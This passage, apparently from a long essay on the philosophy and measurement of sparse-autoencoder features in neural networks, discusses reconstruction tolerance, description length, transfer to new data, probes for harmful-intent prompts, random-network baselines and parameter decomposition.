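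Which features count as real depends on the criterion as well as the tolerance. By Dennett's criterion, a set of features only has to give a shorter description than using no features. A does so at any tolerance stricter than about 50%, and B at any stricter than about 8%, so only A's features count as real at 10%, while both sets do at 1%. If we accept only the features in the shortest description, A's are real at 10% and B's at 1%. If a feature has to belong to the shortest description at every tolerance, neither set qualifies.

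These answers assume that A and B have no features in common. If B contained all of A's features and many others, A's features would be in the shortest description at both tolerances, and the choice of tolerance would affect only whether the additional features were included.

### Which features are active

Even with a single dictionary, the activation doesn't always determine which features are active. Suppose a dictionary has a direction f₁ for legal text, a direction f₂ for French, and a third direction equal to f₂ − 0.5f₁. (I ignore the rule that directions have a length of one.) As with the animal and bird features, there are then two ways to write the activation for a French contract:

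f₁ + f₂ = 1.5f₁ + (f₂ − 0.5f₁).

Both sides use two active features and rebuild the activation exactly, so they have the same L0 and the same reconstruction error. The choosing problem is that these metrics give no reason to prefer either side, even though people who had labelled the three features would explain the activation differently depending on which side they were given.

The SAE's encoder is a convenient way to find strengths, but its output doesn't settle which combination to use. Researchers could train a second encoder for the same dictionary, and it might produce the other combination.

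Description length is a better tie-breaker, because unusual strengths take more bits to encode. If the legal feature has a strength of about 1 on half of the tokens where it is active, and about 1.5 on one in 32, encoding its strength takes 1 bit on the left-hand side and 5 bits on the right. The left-hand side is then 4 bits shorter, if the other feature takes the same number of bits on both sides.

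Tolerating some error allows many more combinations of feature strengths to rebuild an activation closely enough. The one with the shortest description will tend to omit weak or rare features. Identifying a feature active on one token in 100,000 takes about 17 bits, compared with 7 for one active on one token in 100. Whether a rare feature counts as active on a given token can therefore depend on the tolerance, even if the dictionary stays the same.

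### A minimum or a knee in the curve

One way to avoid an arbitrary tolerance is to look for a special point on the trade-off curve. Reconstruction error keeps falling as researchers allow more features, so it has no useful minimum. Many people look instead for a knee, where a steep curve begins to flatten. Anthropic's researchers found no knee for their MNIST classifiers, and one would have been weak evidence because its appearance depends on the scale of the axes. If each additional 384 bits halves the error, the curve seems to have a knee on ordinary axes but is a straight line when the error axis is logarithmic.

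The total description length can have a real minimum if it includes the corrections. Once the tolerance is smaller than every dictionary's error, tightening it further adds the same number of bits to each total, so the ranking stops changing. In the example, B's total is 276 bits shorter than A's at every tolerance below 2%. A sender who transmits the activations at a fixed, high precision, as Ramírez and Sapiro did with image patches, therefore doesn't have to choose a tolerance.

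This is probably the least arbitrary option if researchers want to use only the activations. But it counts every part of the error equally, whether or not the network uses it, so B might win only because it describes variation that later layers ignore.

### The network's own noise

Physicists don't try to explain measurements more precisely than the noise in their instruments allows, and a network's own noise might set a similar limit. But a trained network normally has very little noise, because it computes the same activations each time it processes the same text, apart from rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounding changes a number by at most about 0.4%, so the squared error is less than 0.002% of the number's square. A tolerance that strict would require a nearly exact description.

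Interference between features is a larger source of noise. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a squared cosine of 1/768 on average. If 34 features of equal strength are active, a reading of one of them includes noise from the other 33, with a variance of about 4% of the feature's squared strength. With 200 active features, the figure is about 26%. The network evidently has to cope with some such noise, so this would be a sensible basis for a tolerance. But the calculation requires the number of active features, which is one of the things researchers wanted the tolerance to help them find.

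### The effect on predictions

Researchers can also replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure how much worse the network's predictions become. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives a reason to prefer this test. It treats a layer and its SAE as solving different rate–distortion problems, with distortion measured by lost task performance for the layer and by squared error for the SAE. Losing a direction with little variance might greatly reduce task performance while barely increasing the squared error.

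The usual measure is the share of the loss recovered,

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀),

where H is the network's ordinary prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstructions, and H₀ is its loss when all the activations in the layer are set to zero. Suppose these are 4, 4.3 and 17 bits per token. The SAE then recovers 97.7% of the loss, which sounds excellent. But an increase of 0.3 bits means that the network typically gives the correct token a probability about 19% lower than before. The percentage looks high mainly because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage.

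Prediction loss and description length are both measured in bits, but minimising their sum doesn't remove the need to choose a tolerance. In the same example, omitting the features altogether adds 13 bits per token to the loss, while sending them takes hundreds, so the sum is smallest with no features. Prediction loss therefore has to serve as a limit, and somebody still has to decide whether that limit is 0.3 bits or 0.03.

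### Recovering known features

In artificial data, researchers know the true features and can check which settings recover them. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses this method to argue that L0 has a correct value. One data set had five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The first tended to occur together with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Another SAE started at the correct solution but was allowed only 1.8 active features on average. Training moved it away from that solution by mixing part of the first feature's direction into each of the other four. When the first feature instead tended to be absent if the others were present, training mixed a negative amount of its direction into the other four.

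Mixing features in this way lowers the reconstruction error. In a larger data set with 50 features, 11 were active on average. A trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the true directions, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88, so the correct dictionary would look worse on a plot of the trade-off curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, training moves an SAE away from the true directions even if it starts there. An L0 of 18, which was too high, also produced mixtures, but many of the features were still correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every feature.

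Mencattini and colleagues' simplest model has three concepts and a dictionary with room for only two directions. Adding concept i to the direction for concept j lowers the reconstruction error if i is present on more than half of the inputs that contain j, because the mixed direction then supplies i correctly more often than it adds i by mistake. On this account, mixed features are the best way to use a limited dictionary, so better training wouldn't remove them.

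In the data set with 50 features, MDL can find the true features, but only with a fairly strict tolerance. With 7 bits per strength, sending five active features out of 50 takes about 63 bits, and sending 11 takes about 139. If the tolerance is a squared error of 3, the mixed dictionary meets it and gives the shorter description. If the sender must correct the mixed dictionary's errors, and they are spread evenly over the 50 dimensions that the features occupy, the true dictionary gives the shorter description once the tolerance falls below about 0.33.

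Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that MDL can't choose an L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because it requires all the SAEs to have nearly the same error. This is a fair criticism of Ayonrinde and colleagues' procedure, which leaves the bits needed to correct reconstruction errors out of the description length, but it doesn't apply to a code that includes them.

For real networks, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions as a guide instead. Mixed directions share components, so they overlap more. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. In layers of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of features were also best at identifying labelled concepts at roughly that L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so on this evidence they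 probably contain mixed directions.

The guide is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the right one. In one Gemma layer, the average hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values. In another layer, the researchers suspect that some features had become purer at an L0 of 750 while others had become more mixed. If so, no single L0 is correct for the whole dictionary.

Tests on larger artificial data confirm that a low error isn't a reliable sign of the right features. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features, with 34 active on average, and trained SAEs with an L0 between 15 and 45. Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation, came closest to the true directions but had poor reconstructions. Another type, which selects features one after another, lowered its error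 by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features.

The researchers built all their artificial data from linear directions, so a realist who set the tolerance this way would be assuming part of what the test was meant to show.

### The user's purpose

The tolerance can instead depend on what people want to do with the features. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 1,000 and scored them on eight measures. A low L0 often made features easier for people to interpret. A high L0 gave better reconstructions and better results on RAVEL, a test in which researchers try to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Intermediate values sometimes did best at identifying labelled concepts. An SAE's position on the trade-off curve did not reliably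 predict its other scores. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no L0 is best for every task and suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

Some of these scores are doubtful. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the benchmark's measures and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. One is targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether deleting the features for one concept leaves other concepts intact. Its scores got worse as SAEs trained for longer. This measure also most strongly favoured an L0 above 400, so that preference deserves little weight. The most reliable measure was an expanded test of labelled concepts with 113 data sets. The peak near an L0 of 200 is more credible because it came from a similar collection of more than 100 tasks. The suggested compromise of 50 to 150 may therefore lie in the range where features are mixed.

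The task that a reconstruction is for can determine fairly precisely how much error to tolerate. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, rounded the activations of DINOv3, an image model, more and more coarsely and checked how well simple classifiers could still use them. Performance at classifying images and dividing them into regions hardly fell until about 20% of the variance was lost. Depth estimation was more sensitive, keeping 95% of its accuracy only if the loss was no more than about 10%. These thresholds may not apply to SAEs, though, because an SAE could lose exactly the directions that a task needs.

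Fel and colleagues then compared description lengths, including corrections, at both tolerances. They wanted to know whether the basic unit should be a single direction or a block, which is a small group of directions that become active together. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions at 20%, and the results at 10% were similar, so their conclusion doesn't depend on which of the three tasks a user cares about.

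How much reconstruction error to tolerate often depends on the task, in which case two people with different purposes will choose different dictionaries. Dennett would accept this, as he did for the two observers who bet on the same series of dots. A realist would find it less satisfactory, because the network is the same in both cases.

### Different scales or products of the setting

A rainforest realist can treat the tolerance as a choice of scale. Temperature is a good way to describe a gas if small errors don't matter, and it remains real even though a much longer description could list every molecule. Dictionaries A and B might similarly describe a layer at two levels of detail. Each set of features would be real at its own scale, and we wouldn't need to find one correct tolerance.

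This is plausible if the coarse features summarise the finer ones, as a feature for animals summarises features for cats and dogs. The mixtures that appear at a low L0 don't do this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature for French poetry that includes a negative amount of "Harry Potter" only because the two rarely occur together. Such a feature may reduce the average error, but predicting the effect of strengthening it would still require considering French poetry and Harry Potter separately. It therefore isn't a further entity at a coarser scale by Franklin and Robertson's standard of screening off.

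A stricter realist could say that a feature fails the test if it appears at only one setting. Physicists became confident about atoms because different experiments agreed, and a feature that disappears when L0 changes from 60 to 70 has no comparable support. The setting explains such a feature better than the network does. But requiring a feature to appear at *every* setting would be too strict. It would rule out temperature, as well as the general features that vanish from middle-sized dictionaries and return in larger ones.

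It seems more reasonable to report the range of tolerances over which a feature belongs to the shortest description. This range would be about 3.3% to 50% for the features found only in A, and everything below 3.3% for those found only in B. How wide the range must be is still a matter of judgement, but the case for a feature being real is much stronger if it passes at every tolerance from 1% to 20% than if it passes only at 7%.

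## Whether learned features carry over to new data

A feature might belong to the shortest description at every reasonable tolerance and still reflect chance properties of the text used to train the dictionary. Ladyman and Ross exclude such patterns by requiring a real pattern to be projectible, meaning it supports correct predictions about cases outside the sample. A dictionary can meet this requirement to different degrees. It might compress new activations from the same source of text. It might also compress activations from a different source, or a new dictionary trained on that source might contain the same features. At the most demanding level, a feature's label or strength might predict something else about unseen inputs, such as whether a prompt is harmful.

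### More text from the same source

Researchers can set aside some text before training and later count the bits it takes to describe the network's activations on that text. This exposes memorisation, because a dictionary with a separate entry for every recorded activation would fail on new text, where almost no activation exactly repeats an old one.

An ordinary SAE can memorise very little of a large training set, because its dictionary is tiny by comparison. Good performance on the training text should therefore carry over to more text of the same kind.

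But principal components would pass this test too. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to summarise data with perpendicular directions. The data vary most along the first direction, and each later one captures the most remaining variation. These directions compress new activations because the overall shape of the data hardly changes between large samples, but they needn't correspond to anything the network represents separately.

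### Text from a different source

A dictionary can do worse on unfamiliar text just because features occur there at different rates. Suppose a feature for legal citations is active on 1% of tokens in web pages and 10% in court judgments. Recording when the feature is active in the judgments takes about 0.68 bits per token with a code designed for web pages, compared with 0.47 with a code that uses the right frequency. The feature's direction still works equally well, and researchers can fix the code by changing the assumed frequency from 1% to 10%.

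The problem is more serious if the dictionary's directions no longer fit the new data. Suppose the dictionary leaves 10% of the variance unexplained on web pages and 20% on judgments. If the errors are Gaussian and spread evenly over 768 neurons, correcting them takes 384 more bits per token on judgments than on web pages. The dictionary still saves about 890 bits per token on corrections compared with using no features, so it compresses the judgments if encoding the features takes fewer bits than that.

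Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *FaithfulSAE*, but measured damage to the network's predictions instead of bits. They trained SAEs on two public text collections, FineWeb and the Pile, and on text that each language model had generated from an empty prompt, then tested every SAE on five collections. How well the SAEs carried over depended on their training text. Those trained on FineWeb did considerably more damage overall than those trained on the model's own text, while those trained on the Pile did about as well as those trained on the model's own text.

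### Finding the same features again

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues retrained dictionaries on different text to see whether the same features reappeared. For their two embedding models, they used the full collection of texts and four parts of it. Two parts came from separating the data sets built from Wikipedia from all the others, and two came from dividing the data sets at random. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, with 64 active per text.

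Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary matched a direction in another with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Matching features by when and how strongly they activated gave 22% to 61%. For principal components, the median share of matching directions was 1% and the highest was 15%. Peng and colleagues infer that similarity between the text collections can't fully explain the overlap between the SAEs.

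The inference is reasonable, but principal components are a fairly weak baseline. If two of them have nearly equal variance, a slight change in the data can rotate both axes so far within the plane they span that neither matches an original axis, even though the plane is the same.

A better comparison is between dictionaries trained on the same text with different seeds. In the Gemini dictionaries, 87% of directions matched across seeds with 4,096 features and 54.5% with 32,768, so the figure for 16,384 presumably lies in between. Pairs of dictionaries near the top of the 26–59% range may therefore lose few matches to the change of text, while those near the bottom have less than half as many matches as they would with only a new seed. The higher figures may be partly due to shared texts, because the full collection overlaps with each of its parts.

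Features that were common in both collections were more likely to have a match, as the recovery principle predicts. So a missing match is often not evidence against a feature. For example, we wouldn't expect a dictionary trained on text without Korean to include a feature for Korean.

A few features carried over from text to images. Gemini's embedding model accepts both, and Peng and colleagues found features that respond to a colour whether it appears as a word, a numerical colour code or an image, even though they had trained the dictionaries only on text. This is better evidence than another match between similar texts, because images and words share few superficial properties.

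### Text that the model doesn't know

Cho and colleagues suspected that when an SAE is trained on text unlike anything the language model has learned to handle, its features reflect the text more than the model. They tested this with Pythia models, whose training text is public. For unfamiliar text, they used collections of instructions and answers, since these models had not learned to follow instructions. They trained two SAEs with different seeds on each collection and measured the share of directions that matched between the two.

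| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN | 61% | 13% |

These figures measure agreement between seeds on the same text, so they don't show whether features learned on one collection reappear on another. They suggest that unfamiliar text makes features depend more on the seed, at least in the larger model. In the smaller model, only FLAN made a difference.

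The variety of the text may matter as well as its familiarity. In five other models, web text mostly gave slightly more agreement than the model's own text. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, agreement was 22% with web text and 18% with the model's own text. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models have learned. Variety could also explain some of the results for Pythia, since a narrow collection contains fewer combinations of features, and an SAE needs varied combinations to tell features apart.

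### Predicting harmful intent

A feature that recurs may not predict anything new. Researchers often test whether a feature is predictive with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations. A linear probe can give a weight to every number in the activation, while a sparse SAE probe uses the strengths of only a few features. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

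Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. The 4,046 training prompts included some jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards). The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from different collections, which included new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful. They expected sparse SAE probes to do better on these shifted data, because a probe with only a few features has less opportunity to rely on accidental cues.

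The linear probe scored 1.0 on ordinary test prompts and above 0.999 on the shifted ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features fit them and did well on ordinary test prompts, but was distinctly worse on the shifted ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which lets a probe use every feature at once. These probes had a lower AUC than probes on the original activations, by 0.0018 on ordinary test prompts and by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on shifted ones. A reconstruction that seems to preserve a concept on familiar data may therefore preserve it much less well on other data.

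One feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed differences like this between the two sets before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

### Grammar, living rooms and French

A single task might suit SAEs badly, so it helps to test many. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page. Under ordinary conditions, SAE probes beat the best baseline on 2.2% of them. The results were no better with little training data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

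In eight of the tasks, the test data differed from the training data. The researchers changed the language in three, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in another three, and used harder versions of existing language tests in the other two. A linear probe usually generalised better than the SAE probe.

One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

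This failure counts against the label more than the feature. If the label had been "the English phrase 'living room'", it would have correctly predicted that the feature doesn't activate on the French text. A pattern doesn't have to hold everywhere to be projectible, just as the ideal gas law is useful although it fails near the point where a gas condenses. But researchers need to state a feature's range before they test it. Otherwise they could defend any feature by adding each failure to its label as an exception.

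Another feature seemed to detect labelling errors in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The feature, which was for ungrammatical text, was active on many sentences labelled "grammatical". When Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, their majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the feature was right considerably more often than a linear probe. This advantage is less impressive because the two had about the same accuracy overall. The feature must therefore have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences, as would any classifier that disagreed with the labels more often.

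Better compression has not clearly improved prediction. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), a post about the same study, says that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. The researchers compared eight SAE designs and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What a failed probe counts against

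An SAE computes its features' strengths from the activation, so the strengths can't contain any information about harmful intent that the activation lacks. The best possible probe on the activation will therefore always do at least as well as the best probe on the features. An SAE can help only by making a good rule easier to find. If it doesn't, the features are less useful than people hoped, but they could still be real.

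Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a similar point in an exchange about the DeepMind results. He expects that sparse probes might not generalise much better even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which isn't specific to SAEs. He thinks a fairer test would let people use the feature labels, for example to remove gender features from a classifier that shouldn't rely on gender. That method has worked on a task with short biographies, although deleting gendered words also works well there.

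Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for their result.

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- The dictionary may represent accidental cues just as well as the relevant concepts.

Only bad or missing directions would count against the dictionary as a description of the network. The drop in the probe's performance when it uses reconstructions suggests that the dictionary has such flaws. A probe on the reconstruction can combine any number of features, so the complexity of harmful intent can't explain the drop.

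*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar diagnosis with artificial data. The researchers trained SAEs on some combinations of known features and tested them on others. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, while only the test data pairs 1 with 3. SAEs often failed on the new combinations. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a slower algorithm, which searches for the best combination separately for each input, didn't solve the problem. When the researchers gave the same algorithm the true directions, it recovered the features almost perfectly.

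So the main problem in these experiments was that the SAEs had learned the wrong directions, not that the data lacked sparse features. New combinations of subjects are a particularly good test for mixed directions. The feature for French poetry that includes a negative amount of "Harry Potter" causes little error when the two subjects appear separately, but it would be inaccurate on a French poem about Harry Potter.

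The evidence from real networks is more limited. On all eight tasks with Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary used with the slower algorithm beat TopK SAEs. With Pythia 70M, it was the only unsupervised method to do better than a probe on the original activations. Some 2025 failures may therefore reflect how researchers trained and used SAEs. How well SAEs learn directions also depends heavily on the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in their artificial data, while Gerasimov and colleagues recovered 80 of 100 almost perfectly in theirs.

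### Which features pass

Common features for simple, well-defined concepts carry over best to new data. They help compress new text, often reappear when the training text changes, and can predict labels on unseen examples. Peng and colleagues used one set of labelled examples to pick the best feature for each of many word beginnings, places and species, then scored those features on another set. The scores generally rose with dictionary size and were highest in the two largest dictionaries.

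Features for a phrase in a single language can predict very well within that language, but their labels are often too broad. The evidence that rare features are real is weaker. They are less likely to reappear on different text, and the unstable features in GPT-2, which also tend to be rare, contribute little to reconstructing its activations. Some rare features may be real but too uncommon for the dictionary to learn reliably. For a broad concept such as harmful intent, no single feature passed the prediction test, even though the activations contained almost all the information needed.

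### Would success be a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, because in both cases scientists posit things they can't see to explain what they can. A realist about features can then use a well-known argument from the philosophy of science, usually credited to Hilary Putnam, that if a theory keeps predicting new observations correctly, its success would be a miracle unless the entities it posits were real, or nearly so.

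How strongly agreement between SAEs supports the existence of features depends on how likely that agreement would be without them. Chance matches are too rare to explain it, but SAEs might also agree because different collections of text share structure that the network doesn't use. Suppose agreement is 90% likely if the features are real and 60% likely if they only summarise the text. Seeing agreement should then raise someone's confidence that the features are real from 50% to only 60%.

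Agreement between networks is ambiguous in the same way. Peng and colleagues matched features by activity and found that about 11,000 features in the largest Gemini dictionary, or 8%, have a close counterpart in the largest Nemotron dictionary. Both networks might represent these features, or both dictionaries might reflect the same regularities in the texts. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can help distinguish these explanations.

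The linear probe for harmful intent poses a harder problem for the argument because it predicted better than any SAE feature. By the same reasoning, we should have more reason to call its direction real. Yet Smith and colleagues think the probe may capture a mixture of many concepts. Its success is good evidence that harmful and harmless prompts differ along that direction, but not that the network uses the direction as a unit.

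Rival dictionaries create a similar difficulty. If two features fill a plane evenly, a linear probe that uses both makes exactly the same predictions after someone rotates the axes and the probe's weights together, so its success isn't evidence for one pair of axes over the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure faithfulness by how closely the activations given by an explanation match the network's own at each layer. Two dictionaries with equally good reconstructions would score the same. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation, but researchers couldn't tell from this which of the two dictionaries was closer to it.

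A realist can again claim only that what the rivals share is real, which here is the plane, and physics has a precedent for this. Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light correctly implied that a bright spot would appear at the centre of a disc's shadow, although the ether that he thought carried the waves does not exist. Physicists kept much of the mathematics and gave up the ether. Similarly, a dictionary's success might be evidence that the subspace its features span is real, without being evidence that each direction in it is real.

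New data can sometimes support the individual directions as well. If two perpendicular features always occur together at equal strength in the training text, a single direction halfway between them reconstructs both perfectly. If one feature then occurs alone in new text, the merged direction leaves a large error that the separate directions avoid entirely. But if activations from the new text fill a plane as evenly as those from the old text did, the rotated axes will reconstruct them as well as the original axes do, however much text researchers collect.

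## Whether to compress activations, behaviour or weights

Every test so far has counted the bits needed to describe a table of activations. The input text and the network's weights together determine that table, so a short description of it may reflect regularities in either. At the bottom of a language model, for example, each activation is a fixed vector that the network looks up for the current token. A dictionary with one direction for each of 50,000 tokens reproduces these activations exactly, with one active feature at a time. It takes far fewer bits than a list of the activations, and it works equally well on new text. But its features only identify the current token, which the text already contains.

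If activations in higher layers compress mainly for this reason, their features are real patterns in the text that the network merely passes along. Researchers have checked for this by running SAEs on untrained networks. Others have compressed the network's outputs or weights instead.

### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. In another they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest, and in a third they used the weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a token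 repeated.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples where it was active, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated it. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. Measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar between trained and random weights.

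A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose that activations are sparse sums x = Dz + noise, where D holds the directions and z the strengths. A layer with random weights W turns x into

Wx = (WD)z + W(noise).

The layer changes the directions but not the strengths, so an SAE can find the same sparse structure before and after it. Real layers are also nonlinear, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that word vectors became somewhat easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random two-layer network. They leave open whether random networks mostly preserve sparse structure or help to create it.

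The features did differ between random and trained networks. Those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "small". Features from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, and some of these broad features still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained networks. They also suggest that a random network performs a simple computation, which an SAE may describe faithfully.

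Earlier comparisons were more favourable to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more from a trained chess-playing network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suspect that language is a special case because meaningful words are usually rare, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be.

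Agreement between seeds seems to be a better test than description scores, since most of the stable features in GPT-2 disappeared when its weights were random. The unstable features also look more like those of a random network. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features.

### Dictionaries with random directions

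Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised the dictionary. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three versions with restricted training. One had random directions that training couldn't change, and another had a random, fixed encoder. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

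In the headline results, the baselines scored 0.87 for the accuracy of automatic descriptions, and ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. The baselines scored 0.69 and the SAEs 0.72 for identifying a labelled concept with a single feature. For editing one fact without disturbing others, the baselines scored 0.73 and the SAEs 0.72.

The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a perpendicular direction useful to the SAE, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With completely fixed random directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Those dictionaries still identified concepts about as well as ordinary SAEs, probably because, with so many features, some will match any given concept by chance.

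Description length separates the dictionaries much more clearly. The table uses the results for one type of SAE with 160 active features and the rule that halving the typical error saves one bit per number.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Extra bits per token for corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 79% | 560 |
| Random encoder | 60% | 1,630 |
| Random directions | 58% | 1,710 |

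The one advantage of random directions is that the sender can transmit the seed that generated them instead of the directions themselves, but this saves only about 5 bits per token when spread over the 500 million training tokens. So the trained dictionary gives a far shorter description, although its features are hardly easier to label. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs, and the bit counts support that reading. But the bit counts don't establish whether the regularities the trained dictionary uses come from the text or from what the network has learned.

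### Compressing behaviour

An obvious remedy is to ignore any part of the activations that makes no difference to what the network does. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) put the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation, ran the rest of the network, and trained the SAE to keep the predictions the same. If y is the network's usual distribution over next tokens and ŷ is the distribution after the replacement, the loss is

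KL(ŷ, y) + φ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty on feature strengths is the same as in an ordinary SAE. The part of Dennett's bit map now belongs to a list of the network's predictions for every input, and an error in the activations counts only if it changes a prediction.

The danger is that the reconstruction may produce the right prediction by an unusual route through the later layers. A second version of the method therefore adds the average squared error at those layers,

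(β/n)(‖â₁ − a₁‖² + … + ‖âₙ − aₙ‖²),

where a₁ to aₙ are the normal activations of the n later layers that they compare and â₁ to âₙ are the ones that follow the replacement.

Both versions needed far fewer features than ordinary SAEs. The table compares three dictionaries that raise the prediction loss by similar amounts when used on a middle layer of GPT-2. The last column uses the earlier estimate, which counts 7 bits for each active feature's strength plus the bits needed to identify the feature.

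| Error measured in | L0 | Features in use | Increase in loss | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 1,504 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 589 |
| Predictions and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 768 |

More than half of the ordinary dictionary's bits therefore encode detail that hardly affects the predictions. This is good evidence that the shortest description of the activations isn't the shortest description of what the network uses.

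But compressing predictions alone allows more rival sets of features. The dictionaries trained only on predictions learned quite different features from different seeds, while ordinary SAEs and the version with later layers were much more consistent. This is because many different activations can lead to the same prediction. If the later layers respond only to the sum of two numbers, a dictionary can replace 3 and 1 with 4 and 0 without changing the prediction, but an ordinary SAE has to distinguish the two pairs. The version with later layers seems the best compromise, but it is more consistent because it has to match activations as well as predictions.

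Later researchers have carried the idea of measuring error at the output over to the weights.

### Splitting the weights

Unlike activations and behaviour, a network's weights don't change with the input text. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and try to write it as a sum of components. A component might store the fact that the sky is blue, using a few weights from several layers. If the network isn't using that fact on some input, removing the component should leave the output unchanged.

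Their stated aim is to minimise the description length of the components the network uses on each input. A neuron-by-neuron account of the whole network is the equivalent of the bit map, perfectly accurate but longer than necessary. They turn this aim into three conditions.

- The components must add up to the original weights: P₁ + P₂ + … = θ.
- On each input x, the few most important components, with sum κ(x), must give nearly the same output as the whole network. The loss is the distance between f(x; θ) and f(x; κ(x)).
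- Each active component must be simple. The ideal penalty is the total rank of its weight matrices, where the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can read. In practice they penalise a smooth substitute for rank.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition recovered the known components of three toy networks with a small error. One of these networks computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread individual functions across several layers. Nobody could run the method on a full language model, because every component was as large as the network.

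Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, kept the same aims but used a method that needs less compute. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trained a second network to estimate how important each piece is for each input. Then they switched off random combinations of the unimportant pieces and checked that the output stayed the same.

The current version is adversarial parameter decomposition, from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix as

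W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

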